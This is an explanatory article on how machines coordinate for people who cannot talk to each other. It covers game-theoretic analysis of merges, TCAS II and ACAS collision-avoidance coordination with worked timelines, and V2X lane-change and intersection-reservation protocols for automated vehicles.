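# Machine negotiation on behalf of people who cannot communicate with each other directly

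## Why machines settle matters between people who cannot talk

In machine negotiation, computers reach a joint decision for people who would otherwise have to reach it themselves. Sometimes software bargains over goods and terms for buyers and sellers. Often the people are only trying to get past each other, as when two drivers want the same stretch of road, or two pilots the same airspace, and have no way to discuss it. Their machines can then exchange messages for them or follow shared rules. The field draws mostly on computer science and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It also raises questions of ethics and law, because people have to live with the machines' decisions.

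### Three encounters

Two airliners are flying towards each other at the same altitude, which air traffic control would normally prevent. If each flies at 450 knots, they close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so a gap of five nautical miles lasts twenty seconds. The crews may be listening on different radio frequencies. Even on the same one, they would have to identify each other, find a pause in the radio traffic, agree on who climbs and who descends, and then fly the manoeuvre. Neither crew much minds which aircraft climbs, as long as they do not both climb.

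The second encounter is a merge, where a slip road joins a motorway and two cars arrive level with each other. The drivers are strangers with a few seconds to act. They have indicators, headlights and a horn, but can see little of each other. *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation* (Jansen, 2026) describes everyday traffic as a continuous negotiation over who proceeds first and what counts as an acceptable gap, under time pressure and with each party seeing only part of the situation. Human drivers manage with glances and small movements of the car, but a driverless car has no driver to exchange glances with.

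In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis from rival companies (a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab) blocking one another in the street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two cars. The fullest description comes second-hand from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, whose *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) relays the account of the person who filmed it. The street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and after several rounds of this none of the cars had got through. Each car ran its own company's software, and according to 快科技 the cars had no channel for agreeing with another company's vehicle on which should go first.

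The third encounter takes place indoors, between two telepresence robots. A telepresence robot is a wheeled machine with a camera, a screen and a Wi-Fi link, which somebody far away steers instead of being there in person. *Tangles* (2025) reports that these robots are becoming common in museums and event spaces, and that they collide with people despite their obstacle sensors. Suppose a visitor in Lyon and a visitor in Osaka each steer one through the same museum, and the two robots meet in a corridor. Neither visitor knows who is steering the other robot. They could try to talk through the robots' microphones, but they may share no language, and a delivery robot in the same corridor might have no voice link. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) deliberately created an extreme version of this situation. In one experimental condition, the operators could not speak to one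 another, and the interface hid which robots the others were using and which objects they were moving. Those operators shared a task, however, which strangers in a corridor do not.

Some encounters also cross these categories. In December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi collided with a Serve sidewalk delivery robot. A Serve spokesperson told TechCrunch, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot at the time, as was still the company's practice for crossing intersections. The robotaxi carried no passenger, so the supervisor had nobody in the car to deal with.

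### Principals, agents and what passes between them

A *principal* is the person for whom a machine negotiates or coordinates. An *agent* is the machine or program that acts for a principal towards other agents. In the airliner case the crew is the principal and the aircraft's collision avoidance computer is the agent. A robotaxi is harder to place, because the passenger is the one who wants to get somewhere but the company decides how the car drives. Jansen gives the example of a passenger whose car slows early at a crossing, and who has no practical way to ask for more assertive driving in light traffic. (Jansen's remedy is a "personal mobility agent", a program that would carry one person's preferences into every such encounter.)

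*Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together, whether or not the parties' interests conflict. It can be hard even when they don't conflict. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) describe the "multiple best plan" case, in which several joint actions are equally good for everybody and the only difficulty is picking the same one. The two airliners are in this position, and so are the two robots if the corridor is wide enough for both, since passing on the left works as well as passing on the right. The merge also involves some conflict, because each driver would prefer to go first.

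*Negotiation* is a narrower term for an exchange of proposals and replies by which agents reach a joint decision. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) provides an early and still useful test with four components: no central controller runs the negotiation, information flows both ways, each party evaluates the information from its own perspective, and both sides must select the final agreement. Jansen's merge would pass this test. One car's agent proposes to yield early for comfort, the other proposes to merge if the gap is safe, and the two settle on a manoeuvre within shared safety rules. The *protocol* is the set of fixed rules for which messages an agent may send, when it may send them, and what each message commits it to.

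One-way signalling fails Smith's test because no reply comes back. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes service robots that roamed a university computer science department and kept getting into the hallway dance, in which both parties move to the same side and block each other again. The researchers fitted the robots with LED turn signals and built a test hallway 1.85 metres wide. They chose speeds and distances so that a person who did not react to the signal would come into conflict with the robot. A signal only shows the robot's plan, so avoiding the conflict depends on whether the other party notices the signal, reads it correctly and is willing to adjust.

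In mediation, a neutral third party helps the others reach an outcome. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) describes a mediator who chooses among the possible joint actions by lottery and suggests the winning one to the players, sometimes telling each player only their own part. For example, a roadside unit could toss a coin and suggest which of two merging cars should go first, and either car could decline.

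A central controller, such as a traffic light, orders each driver to stop or go without needing anyone's consent. This is quick and simple as long as the light works. In December 2025, a power failure that at one point affected 130,000 customers put out the lights at major intersections in San Francisco. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). One of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's earlier design criteria was that interaction rules should preferably need no central decision maker, because one becomes a bottleneck and its failure can bring down the whole system.

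### The merge as a game

Suppose two automated cars, A and B, reach the merge at the same moment. Each can go or yield. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the person in car A and the second is the payoff to the person in car B.

| | B goes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic. A crash is far worse than any other outcome, going first is a little better than going second, and if both cars wait, neither gets anywhere.

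Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone (game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium). If A goes and B yields, B would fall from 1 to −100 by going, and A would fall from 3 to 0 by yielding. The outcome in which B goes and A yields is stable for the same reason. Either would do, but nothing in the table favours one over the other. If both cars run the same program, with no randomness, and see mirror-image situations, they will make the same choice, so they will either both go and crash or both yield and stay where they are.

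One solution is for each car to choose at random, going with probability *p* independently of the other. A car that goes gets −100 if the other also goes and 3 if it yields, which averages 3 − 103*p*. A car that yields gets 1 if the other goes and nothing otherwise, which averages *p*. The mixture is stable only if the two averages are equal, since otherwise each car would do better to drop the worse option. Setting 3 − 103*p* = *p* gives *p* = 3/104, a little under 3%. Each car's expected payoff is also 3/104.

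This is a poor result, and most of the loss comes from both cars yielding, which happens in about 94% of encounters. In 5.6% one goes and the other yields, and in roughly one encounter in 1,200 both go. If the cars simply draw again after each stand-off, they need between 17 and 18 draws on average, and about one merge in 68 ends in a crash. We should therefore expect cautious machines that cannot communicate to hesitate for a long time, though we can't say that this explains the Austin street, because nobody outside the companies knows what the three programs were computing.

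Now suppose the two cars toss one fair coin that both can see, and A goes on heads and B goes on tails. They never crash or end up in a stand-off. Each principal gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 2, which is about seventy times the average from independent guessing.

The coin works because it makes the two cars different, and simpler methods can do the same. Rosenschein and Genesereth point out that breaking a symmetry can require only that each agent identify itself and that both follow a common rule, such as "the agent with the lowest name performs the lowest-ordered action". Two cars that exchange serial numbers and let the lower number go first will never collide or hesitate over who goes first. But this rule shares the benefit less evenly than the coin does, because the owner of a very low number would almost always go first.

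Rules of the road do this job too when they give drivers different roles (traffic on the motorway has priority over traffic joining it, for instance). Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss research on giving machines similar "social laws" so that they need not negotiate on the spot. They observe that this approach assumes the designers of the laws control all the machines, and that a machine might do better for its owner by breaking a law that all the others obey. A fixed priority, like a coin toss, also ignores what is at stake for each side. Two cars at an intersection can infer each other's goals from their lanes, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein note, but how much each values getting through is private. A protocol could require each agent to report that value, but each would then have a reason to exaggerate, a problem studied in bargaining theory.

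### Why keep to the result?

Besides breaking the symmetry, the machines need something to stop the car that loses the toss from going anyway.

In the merge game, the payoffs partly explain why each car would obey the coin. If the coin picks A and B expects A to go, B gets 1 by yielding and −100 by going. If A expects B to yield, A gets 3 by going and 0 by hanging back. Neither gains by disobeying as long as it expects the other to obey. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a contract with this property self-enforcing. They cite the game theorist Roger Myerson's result that, when all players can see what the mediator announces, the only self-enforcing non-binding contracts are those that randomise among the Nash equilibria of the original game. The coin toss between "A goes" and "B goes" meets this condition, but a three-way lottery that also included "both yield" would not, because either car could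 do better by going whenever that result came up.

Many useful deals fall outside that class. Rosenschein and Genesereth analyse a version of the game of chicken in which mutual caution pays each side 3, while the two lopsided outcomes pay 5 to one side and 2 to the other. A fair arbiter who picks at random among all three outcomes gives each side 3.33 on average, which is better than always settling for 3. But when the arbiter picks mutual caution, either side could get 5 by breaking its word, so the deal holds only if promises are binding. Both that paper and Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assume that they are, but on a real road somebody has to make them binding.

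The coin is self-enforcing only as long as each car expects the other to obey it. Suppose a manufacturer builds cars that always go. Against cars that obey the coin, such a car gets 3 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −48.5. But if other cars learn to recognise the brand, their best reply is to yield, so the aggressive manufacturer's customers get 3 at every merge and the drivers who yield get 1. A second manufacturer may then copy the first, and when two such cars meet, each gets −100. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have this sort of problem in mind when they ask for stability, meaning that no company should have an incentive to rebuild its agents with different, manipulative strategies. The payoffs of a single merge do not guarantee stability, so it has to come partly from outside the encounter, for example from certification before the car is sold or penalties afterwards.

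### Where the idea came from

Automated negotiation began as a way for computers to share work. In Smith's contract net of 1980, a computer broadcasts a task, idle computers that meet the stated requirements send in bids, and the first computer awards the task to the bidder it ranks best. Smith's example was a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. The computers that process the data look for sensors that are well spread out, while each sensor looks for the nearest processor, and the bidding reconciles these preferences. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) developed the same scheme. Although the scheme used the language of contracts, all its machines worked on one common problem.

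Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. Their examples include autonomous land vehicles from two allied armies that meet with different goals, and an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary "while properly representing the desires of its owner". A Hebrew University page on the university's early research describes their 1985 article as the first work in artificial intelligence to analyse encounters between agents with game theory. By 1996 Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguished two traditions, one in which the whole system maximises some shared good, and one in which agents serve "truly distinct parties" and no shared measure of success exists. Earlier researchers had asked how to program a computer for a given encounter, but they asked what the rules of the encounter should be, leaving each designer free to build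 an agent that follows them. They thought game theory suited this unusually well because it assumes players who fix their rules of behaviour before play starts and then stick to them. That assumption describes people poorly but fitted the programmed computers of the time fairly well.

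## How two aircraft computers choose compatible manoeuvres

Airliners already carry a computer for the head-on encounter described above, called TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System). It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one becomes a collision risk, tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. This instruction is called a *resolution advisory*. When both aircraft carry the system, the two computers must also avoid sending both crews the same way. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes how they do this. It also covers ACAS Xa, a successor that exchanges the same kind of messages but calculates its advisories differently.

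TCAS II is a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart, so it works independently of the controllers and takes no account of their instructions or the crew's plans. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers tried to build devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because complementary manoeuvres need a reliable communications link between the aircraft, as the American regulator, the FAA, explains in its *Introduction to TCAS II version 7.1* (2011).

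### From interrogation to advisory

Every airliner has a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals. About once a second, it broadcasts a 24-bit address assigned to that aircraft. A TCAS II computer that receives the address uses it to interrogate the transponder, which replies with the aircraft's altitude. The computer calculates the distance from the delay before the reply, and uses a directional antenna to find the bearing. The bearing is usually accurate to within 5° but can be off by more than 30°, which is too inaccurate for telling a crew to turn, so TCAS II gives only vertical instructions.

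From successive replies, the computer estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. The simplest estimate is the distance *r* divided by the closing speed *v*. This works badly when one aircraft is slowly catching up with another. At a closing speed of 30 knots, a 35-second warning would come when they were only 0.29 nautical miles apart, and a small turn could then bring them together much sooner. TCAS II instead calculates

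(*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *v*,

where *D* is a safety distance (1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude). The result falls to zero when *r* equals *D*, however slowly the aircraft are closing. In the slow overtaking case, the warning now comes at about 1.26 nautical miles.

The computer also checks whether the aircraft are close in altitude, or soon will be. If the other aircraft falls within fairly wide limits on both tests, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. This *traffic advisory* tells them to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre yet. Most traffic advisories are not followed by a resolution advisory. Airline data collected by EUROCONTROL show roughly one traffic advisory for every 14 short- and medium-haul flights, but a resolution advisory on only one flight in about 3,000.

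A resolution advisory follows if the other aircraft also meets the tighter limits, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. To choose a direction, the computer projects its own aircraft's path if it climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute, allowing the crew five seconds to react. It normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance, with a bias against crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the mildest instruction that achieves a required vertical distance of between 300 and 700 feet, depending on altitude. In a year of European radar data, 64% of initial advisories were instructions to level off.

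### Ruling out a direction

Before choosing a direction, each computer checks for a message from the other aircraft. Suppose aircraft A's computer has already chosen a climb. It will have sent B a message meaning "do not pass above me", so B's computer must choose a downward advisory, though it can still decide how strong that advisory should be. A repeats the message at least once a second while its advisory lasts. B doesn't reply, but it sends a matching restriction of its own once it issues an advisory.

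EUROCONTROL notes in a footnote that the word "coordination" may be misleading because it suggests negotiation, while the computers only transmit their intended manoeuvres. By our earlier definitions, the exchange is coordination but not negotiation, because B can't reject A's choice or propose another.

The computer that acts first usually determines the choice of manoeuvres, because the two seldom classify each other as threats at exactly the same moment and often only one issues an advisory. Both crews received an advisory in only 170 of the 1,072 encounters in the European data (15.9%). In many of the others, the geometry meant that one aircraft's manoeuvre was enough, but in some the second aircraft had no working TCAS II.

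### Why an arbitrary number settles a tie

Occasionally both computers choose a direction before either has received the other's message. TCAS II contains no randomness, so the computers can easily make the same choice and direct both crews to climb. Each computer then receives a message ruling out the direction it has just chosen.

In this case, the aircraft with the higher 24-bit address reverses its advisory and the aircraft with the lower address keeps its own. This is essentially Rosenschein and Genesereth's "lowest name" rule. The reversal can come on the next one-second cycle. Each computer already has both addresses from the radio exchange, so both can compare them and get the same answer without sending anything further. The addresses can be arbitrary as long as they differ.

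Other rules would be less dependable. If each computer decided at random, with even odds, whether to reverse, both or neither would do so half the time, and the crews would still be heading the same way a second later. The more natural rule, that the higher aircraft climbs, gives no answer when both are at the same altitude, and small measurement errors could lead the computers to disagree about which is higher.

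Deciding by a fixed number is unfair. This is a drawback at the merge but hardly matters in the air, because the crew with the lower address only avoids a sudden change of instruction.

The rule depends on each aircraft having a unique address. National authorities assign the addresses, but there are rare reports of transponders programmed with the wrong one. TCAS II ignores any aircraft that broadcasts the same address as its own, so two aircraft with the same address could get no warning of each other.

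### One encounter, second by second

The two airliners in the opening example are level at 35,000 feet and flying towards each other at 450 knots. A has the lower address. At this altitude the time limits are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, and the safety-distance term brings each advisory forward by about half a second. The required vertical distance is 600 feet. In this example, both computers issue their advisories at the same instant and both choose to climb. The table assumes that the crews take the full time allowed, which is five seconds to begin responding to an initial advisory and two and a half for a reversal.

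| Seconds to closest approach | Nautical miles apart | Aircraft A (lower address) | Aircraft B (higher address) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48.5 | 12.1 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 35.5 | 8.9 | "Climb, climb"; sends "do not pass above me" | "Climb, climb"; sends "do not pass above me" |
| 34.5 | 8.6 | Keeps its advisory | "Descend, descend NOW" |
| 32 | 8.0 | Still level | Crew begins to descend |
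| 30.5 | 7.6 | Crew begins to climb | Descending |
| 18 | 4.5 | About 280 feet up; "Level off, level off" | About 320 feet down; "Level off, level off" |
| 0 | 0 | Passes above B | Passes below A |
| Just after | Increasing | "Clear of conflict" | "Clear of conflict" |

The clash lasts one second, so B's crew could well hear the new instruction before they start to climb, although the change might still confuse them.

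The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happens when a crew does not follow its instruction. If B stayed level and A climbed as instructed, A would be 600 feet above B about five seconds before they passed. Climbing would be far more dangerous for B than staying level, because if B climbed at the same rate as A, there would be almost no vertical distance between them.

### Changing direction later

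Compatible advisories can stop working if one aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, so each computer reassesses the encounter every second. It may advise a steeper climb or descent (2,500 feet per minute) or determine that the two aircraft should swap directions. Normally only the aircraft with the lower address may start a swap, and only once per encounter. Its next message forces the other aircraft's advisory to reverse as well.

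Only one computer has the power to reverse the manoeuvres because otherwise the two might take turns. A's computer could order a swap, and B's, working from slightly different measurements, could order a swap back two seconds later. The crews would lose time with every change. If both computers reversed at the same instant, one aircraft would still go up and the other down. It hardly matters which aircraft is in charge, so the choice is based on the address, which both computers already know.

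Later versions make exceptions. Version 7.0 of TCAS II failed to reverse advisories when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. This can happen when one crew follows its advisory and the other moves the same way, as in the Überlingen collision of 2002. EUROCONTROL reports eight more such events in European airspace over the following five years. Version 7.1 detects this pattern, reverses the advisory of the crew that is complying, and changes the other crew's advisory to match what their aircraft is already doing, regardless of which address is lower. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the initial advisory and at least four remain before closest approach, so that the crews have time to respond. ACAS Xa also lets the aircraft with the higher address start a reversal if the other has not yet issued an advisory.

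### What the safety models show

TCAS II follows hand-written rules with fixed thresholds, whereas ACAS Xa uses a table that its designers computed in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. In flight, the computer looks up a penalty for each possible action, including doing nothing, based on the time to closest approach, the relative altitude, both vertical speeds and any current advisory. It adjusts these penalties for the circumstances, including any coordination messages, and chooses the action with the lowest penalty. Like TCAS II, ACAS Xa has no randomness, so it still needs the address rule.

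The usual measure of benefit is the *risk ratio*, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it causes as well as those it fails to prevent. According to EUROCONTROL, the ratio was 4.9% for TCAS II in a 2022 validation study, which means the system cut the risk about twentyfold. For ACAS Xa, the ratio was 4.2% against aircraft that do not broadcast their own position and 3.7% against those that do. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II (638 compared with 1,624). When one pilot did not follow the advisory, ACAS Xa provided about 47% more safety benefit than TCAS II.

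These figures come from models of encounters. The ratios cover only the decision logic, not problems such as faulty tracking of the other aircraft. They also appear to assume that pilots comply, since EUROCONTROL says the corresponding improvement of 16% to 24% applies when pilots follow their advisories. More practically for operators, an older European study estimated that fitting TCAS II to an aircraft reduces its collision risk by a factor of more than three, whatever other aircraft carry.

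Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, however, TCAS II was more effective than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety.

### What pilots do with the advice

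Crews follow the advice much less reliably than the timetable above assumes. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to compare crews' responses with the advice they had received. Under a scoring method that allows for the time an aircraft needs to change vertical direction, crews were correctly following 55% of initial advisories after eight seconds and 54% after twelve. In the other cases, they responded too weakly, too strongly or not at all, or went the opposite way.

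*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) and airline pilots, cites the same research but reports that only 38% of responses were correct and 34% were in the opposite direction. The study scored responses by two methods, which may explain the difference, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined. An early presentation of the results, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), also reported that vertical distance at closest approach was significantly smaller when pilots did not respond correctly.

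In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft had not breached air traffic control's normal separation when the advisory came, so the non-compliance rate does not mean that nearly half of dangerous encounters go unresolved. A crew that levels off too gently with 800 feet to spare counts as non-compliant but may never have been close to a collision. The opposite responses are harder to dismiss, because they left so little room in the worked encounter.

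One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. TCAS II normally has no connection to the autopilot, and crews disconnect it to respond to an advisory. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends an additional function that links the advisories to the autopilot and the flight director (the display that guides the pilot's hand flying).

### Why aviation is an easy case

Both crews want to avoid a collision, so the computers don't need to account for how much each crew values climbing. The choice is also simple because TCAS II chooses only between up and down, and fewer than 1% of advisories involve more than one threatening aircraft. When several are involved, the computers coordinate in pairs.

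Regulation also helps keep the computers compatible. European rules require TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on civil crewed aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide have TCAS II. Four companies make it, but all must use the same decision logic, and their units work with one another. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a computer that never gives way, and customers would gain almost nothing from one anyway. Aircraft still use older versions in some airspace, including that of the United States, but ACAS Xa can coordinate with them.

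The arrangement still depends on working equipment. Judging from radar data, about 1.4% of flights in core Europe have TCAS II out of service. Another 0.6% or so fly with it set to give traffic advisories only, probably mostly because the crew selected the wrong mode. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet, both fitted with TCAS II, collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The jet's transponder had stopped operating without its crew realising, so the airliner's computer could not detect the jet, and the jet's own TCAS II had gone into standby.

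### Aircraft without a pilot on board

ACAS Xu extends the system to large remotely piloted aircraft. It can use radar to detect aircraft without transponders, and it can advise the remote pilot to turn as well as to climb or descend. Its coordination message has separate vertical and horizontal parts. When it encounters an airliner with TCAS II, which issues only vertical advisories, the two systems coordinate vertically. Operators can also have the aircraft carry out advisories automatically, which removes the delay and uncertainty of a human response.

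ACAS sXu is meant for small drones that carry no transponder and do not broadcast their position to other aircraft, so TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu cannot detect them. The drone has to do all the avoiding, and its design assumes that it will start automatically within one second. In principle this is simpler than coordination, because an airliner's computer will not issue an advisory that could clash with the drone's manoeuvre. But the airliner's pilot may see the drone and dodge in the same direction, and no message between the two aircraft can rule that out.

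The original symmetry problem also arises between two small drones. ACAS sXu allows them to coordinate over a direct radio link, but as of April 2025 the aviation industry had not defined one. Some manufacturers of unmanned aircraft also sell avoidance systems with proprietary algorithms, whose manoeuvres may be incompatible with those of TCAS II or the ACAS X family.

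## How road vehicles request, grant and keep a right of way

The aircraft computers described above never request permission, because neither crew minds which way it goes. Drivers, however, usually care who goes first, and their cars' software doesn't have to follow the same decision rules. Many protocols for road vehicles therefore let the other vehicle refuse a request.

### Announcing, agreeing and obeying

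SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, divides cooperation between automated vehicles into four classes in its standard J3216.

| Class | What a vehicle receives | What it does in response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Status-sharing | What another vehicle observes now | Uses the information or ignores it |
| B. Intent-sharing | What another vehicle plans to do | Uses the information or ignores it |
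| C. Agreement-seeking | A proposal for a joint plan | Accepts or refuses |
| D. Prescriptive | An instruction from an authorised body, such as a road operator | Obeys |

*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) gives an example of intent-sharing in which a car broadcasts that it is about to turn left and the car behind slows down to avoid hitting it. The two cars have coordinated without making an *agreement*, which is a joint plan that each vehicle has accepted and relies on the other to carry out. As *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains, the sender follows its planned path however the receiver responds, and the receiver is free to ignore the message.

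Vehicles can agree on a right of way without explicitly accepting or refusing a request. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) distinguishes explicit from implicit ways of seeking agreement. In the implicit kind, a car might broadcast both the path it is on and the path it would prefer to take. If the cars around it then change their own published paths to leave room, it infers that they have accepted. This takes fewer messages, but the inference can be wrong, since a neighbour may have slowed down for some other reason.

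In the prescriptive class, nobody asks for consent. *CoSafe* (2026) has automated cars continually upload their position, speed, planned path and a processed view of their surroundings to a roadside computer. If the computer flags a car's plan as unsafe, it sends only that car a safer path to follow. TCAS II doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes, because its message restricts the other aircraft as an instruction would but comes from an aircraft of equal standing.

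### The standard messages

SAE and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, have each worked on a standard set of messages for agreement-seeking between vehicles (SAE J3186 and ETSI TS 103 561). A message in the SAE format lists the vehicles involved and includes a number identifying the negotiation, because a vehicle may take part in several at once. According to *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022), a request divides the manoeuvre into steps and gives, for each step, the vehicle that performs it and the piece of road it needs.

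*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) presents a lane-change protocol built on the principles of both standards. Suppose car A wants to move into the next lane and car B is in the way.

1. Both cars broadcast an Intent message at least once a second, giving the path they expect to follow over the next few seconds. From these, A works out that it can't change lanes safely unless B makes room, and that B could do so.
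2. A broadcasts a Request every tenth of a second, naming B and giving a start and finish time.
3. If B accepts, it sends a Response every tenth of a second. There is no message for refusing. B simply carries on and promptly sends its next ordinary message, which A treats as a no.
4. On receiving the Response, A starts sending Confirmations. On receiving one of these, B starts sending Status messages and slows down.
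5. A watches the gap and moves across once it is large enough.

This meets the earlier definition of negotiation, although it is a rather thin example, since B can only accept or reject the proposal. The request is small. In the simulations, B brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its new speed, so after five seconds it is nine metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The cars have half a second to agree and at most eight seconds to finish.

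Most earlier protocols let car A ask only the car directly behind the space it is trying to enter. In simulations of a six-lane motorway, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let it ask cars further back as well. Between 20% and 30% of negotiations were with the second car back, about 0.5% were with the third and none were with the fourth, because a gap that opens so far back seldom reaches A in time. The extra negotiations succeeded about as often as the others. It is therefore worth asking the second car if the first refuses, but there is little point in asking cars further back.

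Current evidence suggests that agreement between cars of different makes is still largely a research technique, though it does not rule out trials or use within a single company's fleet. In June 2026, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues described manoeuvre coordination as still "being standardized" by both bodies, with many design questions open, including how a car should choose which vehicle to ask. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperating vehicles, up to May 2026, and found that researchers still evaluate their systems mainly in simulation, on curated benchmarks or on recorded data. The robotaxis that blocked one another in Austin that October reportedly had no communication channel between companies.

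### Booking space at an intersection

A car crossing a busy intersection may conflict with many others, and negotiating with each of them would take a lot of messages. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) instead gave each intersection a computer, the intersection manager, and had approaching cars book a crossing with it. Dresner and Stone compare this to booking a hotel room, where the guest states when they will arrive, how long they will stay and how much space they need, but doesn't have to know how the hotel decides.

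A car requests a reservation by sending its arrival time, speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles, simulates the car's path across them, and checks whether another car has reserved any of the same tiles for the same moment. If not, it confirms the reservation, possibly with restrictions. Otherwise it rejects the request, and it may give a reason or make a counter-offer. A car without a reservation may not enter the intersection.

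In a simple example, two roads cross, each with one four-metre lane in each direction, and traffic drives on the right. The intersection is eight metres square and is divided into four tiles. Car A, which is four metres long and heading north at 10 metres per second, asks to arrive ten seconds from now. Allowing for its length, it needs the south-east tile from 10.0 to 10.8 seconds and the north-east tile from 10.4 to 11.2 seconds. The manager confirms the request.

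Car B, which is the same size and heading west at the same speed, asks to arrive at 10.5 seconds. It would need the north-east tile from 10.5 to 11.3, when A has most of that time booked, so the manager rejects the request. B slows a little and asks for 11.3 seconds instead. It now needs the north-east tile from 11.3 to 12.1 and the north-west tile from 11.7 to 12.5, and both are free. B arrives 0.8 seconds later than it wanted, and neither car stops. (A real system would leave more than a tenth of a second between them.)

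Dresner and Stone measured efficiency by delay, the travel time that the intersection adds. In their simulations, reservations could significantly outperform both traffic lights and stop signs. A light may stop a car when nobody else is coming, and it leaves time between green phases for slow human drivers to clear the intersection. As a forecast, the result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from a purpose-built simulator covering a square 250 metres across, and the largest savings depend on cars that can keep to a booking precisely.

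If the manager lost power, as San Francisco's traffic lights did in 2025, the rule against entering without a reservation would prevent collisions by keeping all vehicles out. The manager also decides which requests to favour, and could serve them in the order it receives them or let cars bid for priority, which is covered in the discussion of bargaining below. Dresner and Stone added an extension that favours emergency vehicles.

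### Asking every vehicle with priority

Another protocol, described in Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, has no manager at the intersection. Traffic rules set the starting priorities, and a car that wants to go ahead of others must get permission from every car that has priority over it. Those cars are its *membership*, which an online service works out from position reports and updates regularly. The car may send a request only if its membership list is recent.

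Suppose car L needs to turn left across the path of two oncoming cars, P and Q. It sends a GET message to both. Each of them predicts when it and L will occupy the intersection, and widens those predictions by a margin for error. In the simulations, the margin was a quarter of the time remaining, so predictions further ahead got wider margins.

If L expects to be in the intersection from 2 to 5 seconds from now, its widened interval runs from 1.5 to 6.25 seconds. P expects to be there from 8 to 10 seconds, which widens to 6 to 12.5. These intervals overlap by a quarter of a second, so P replies DENY, even though the unwidened predictions are three seconds apart. Q is further away and expects to arrive at 12 seconds. Its widened interval starts at 9 seconds, after L's ends, so it can reply GRANT. L needs both permissions, so it sends RELEASE to both cars, which keeps Q from waiting for L to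 cross, and tries again shortly afterwards. Once P has driven through, it drops off the list and L needs only Q's permission.

A car can grant the right of way to only one other vehicle at a time. If it receives a request while making its own, a fixed rule decides which request comes first. The rule may use the cars' directions, the times of their requests and their identifying numbers. Even a protocol based on consent therefore needs a rule like the aircraft address rule for when two parties ask at once.

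If L gets both permissions, it has priority until it has left the intersection. An earlier version of the protocol ended a grant after a fixed time, so if L had broken down halfway across, P could have entered while L was still there. In the later version, P and Q keep out until L sends RELEASE or its reported position shows that it has left.

Casimiro and colleagues prove that the protocol stays safe when messages arrive late or not at all, though it then no longer guarantees that cars keep getting through. The proof assumes that every vehicle has an agent that follows the rules. Their preliminary simulations, which covered only left turns across a priority lane, showed fewer dangerous situations and collisions.

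### When the last message fails

Lost radio messages make agreement harder to reach. In the earlier lane change example, if A's Confirmations never reach B, A still has B's acceptance and treats the agreement as made. Without a Confirmation, B repeats its Response until time runs out, then goes back to normal driving without making room.

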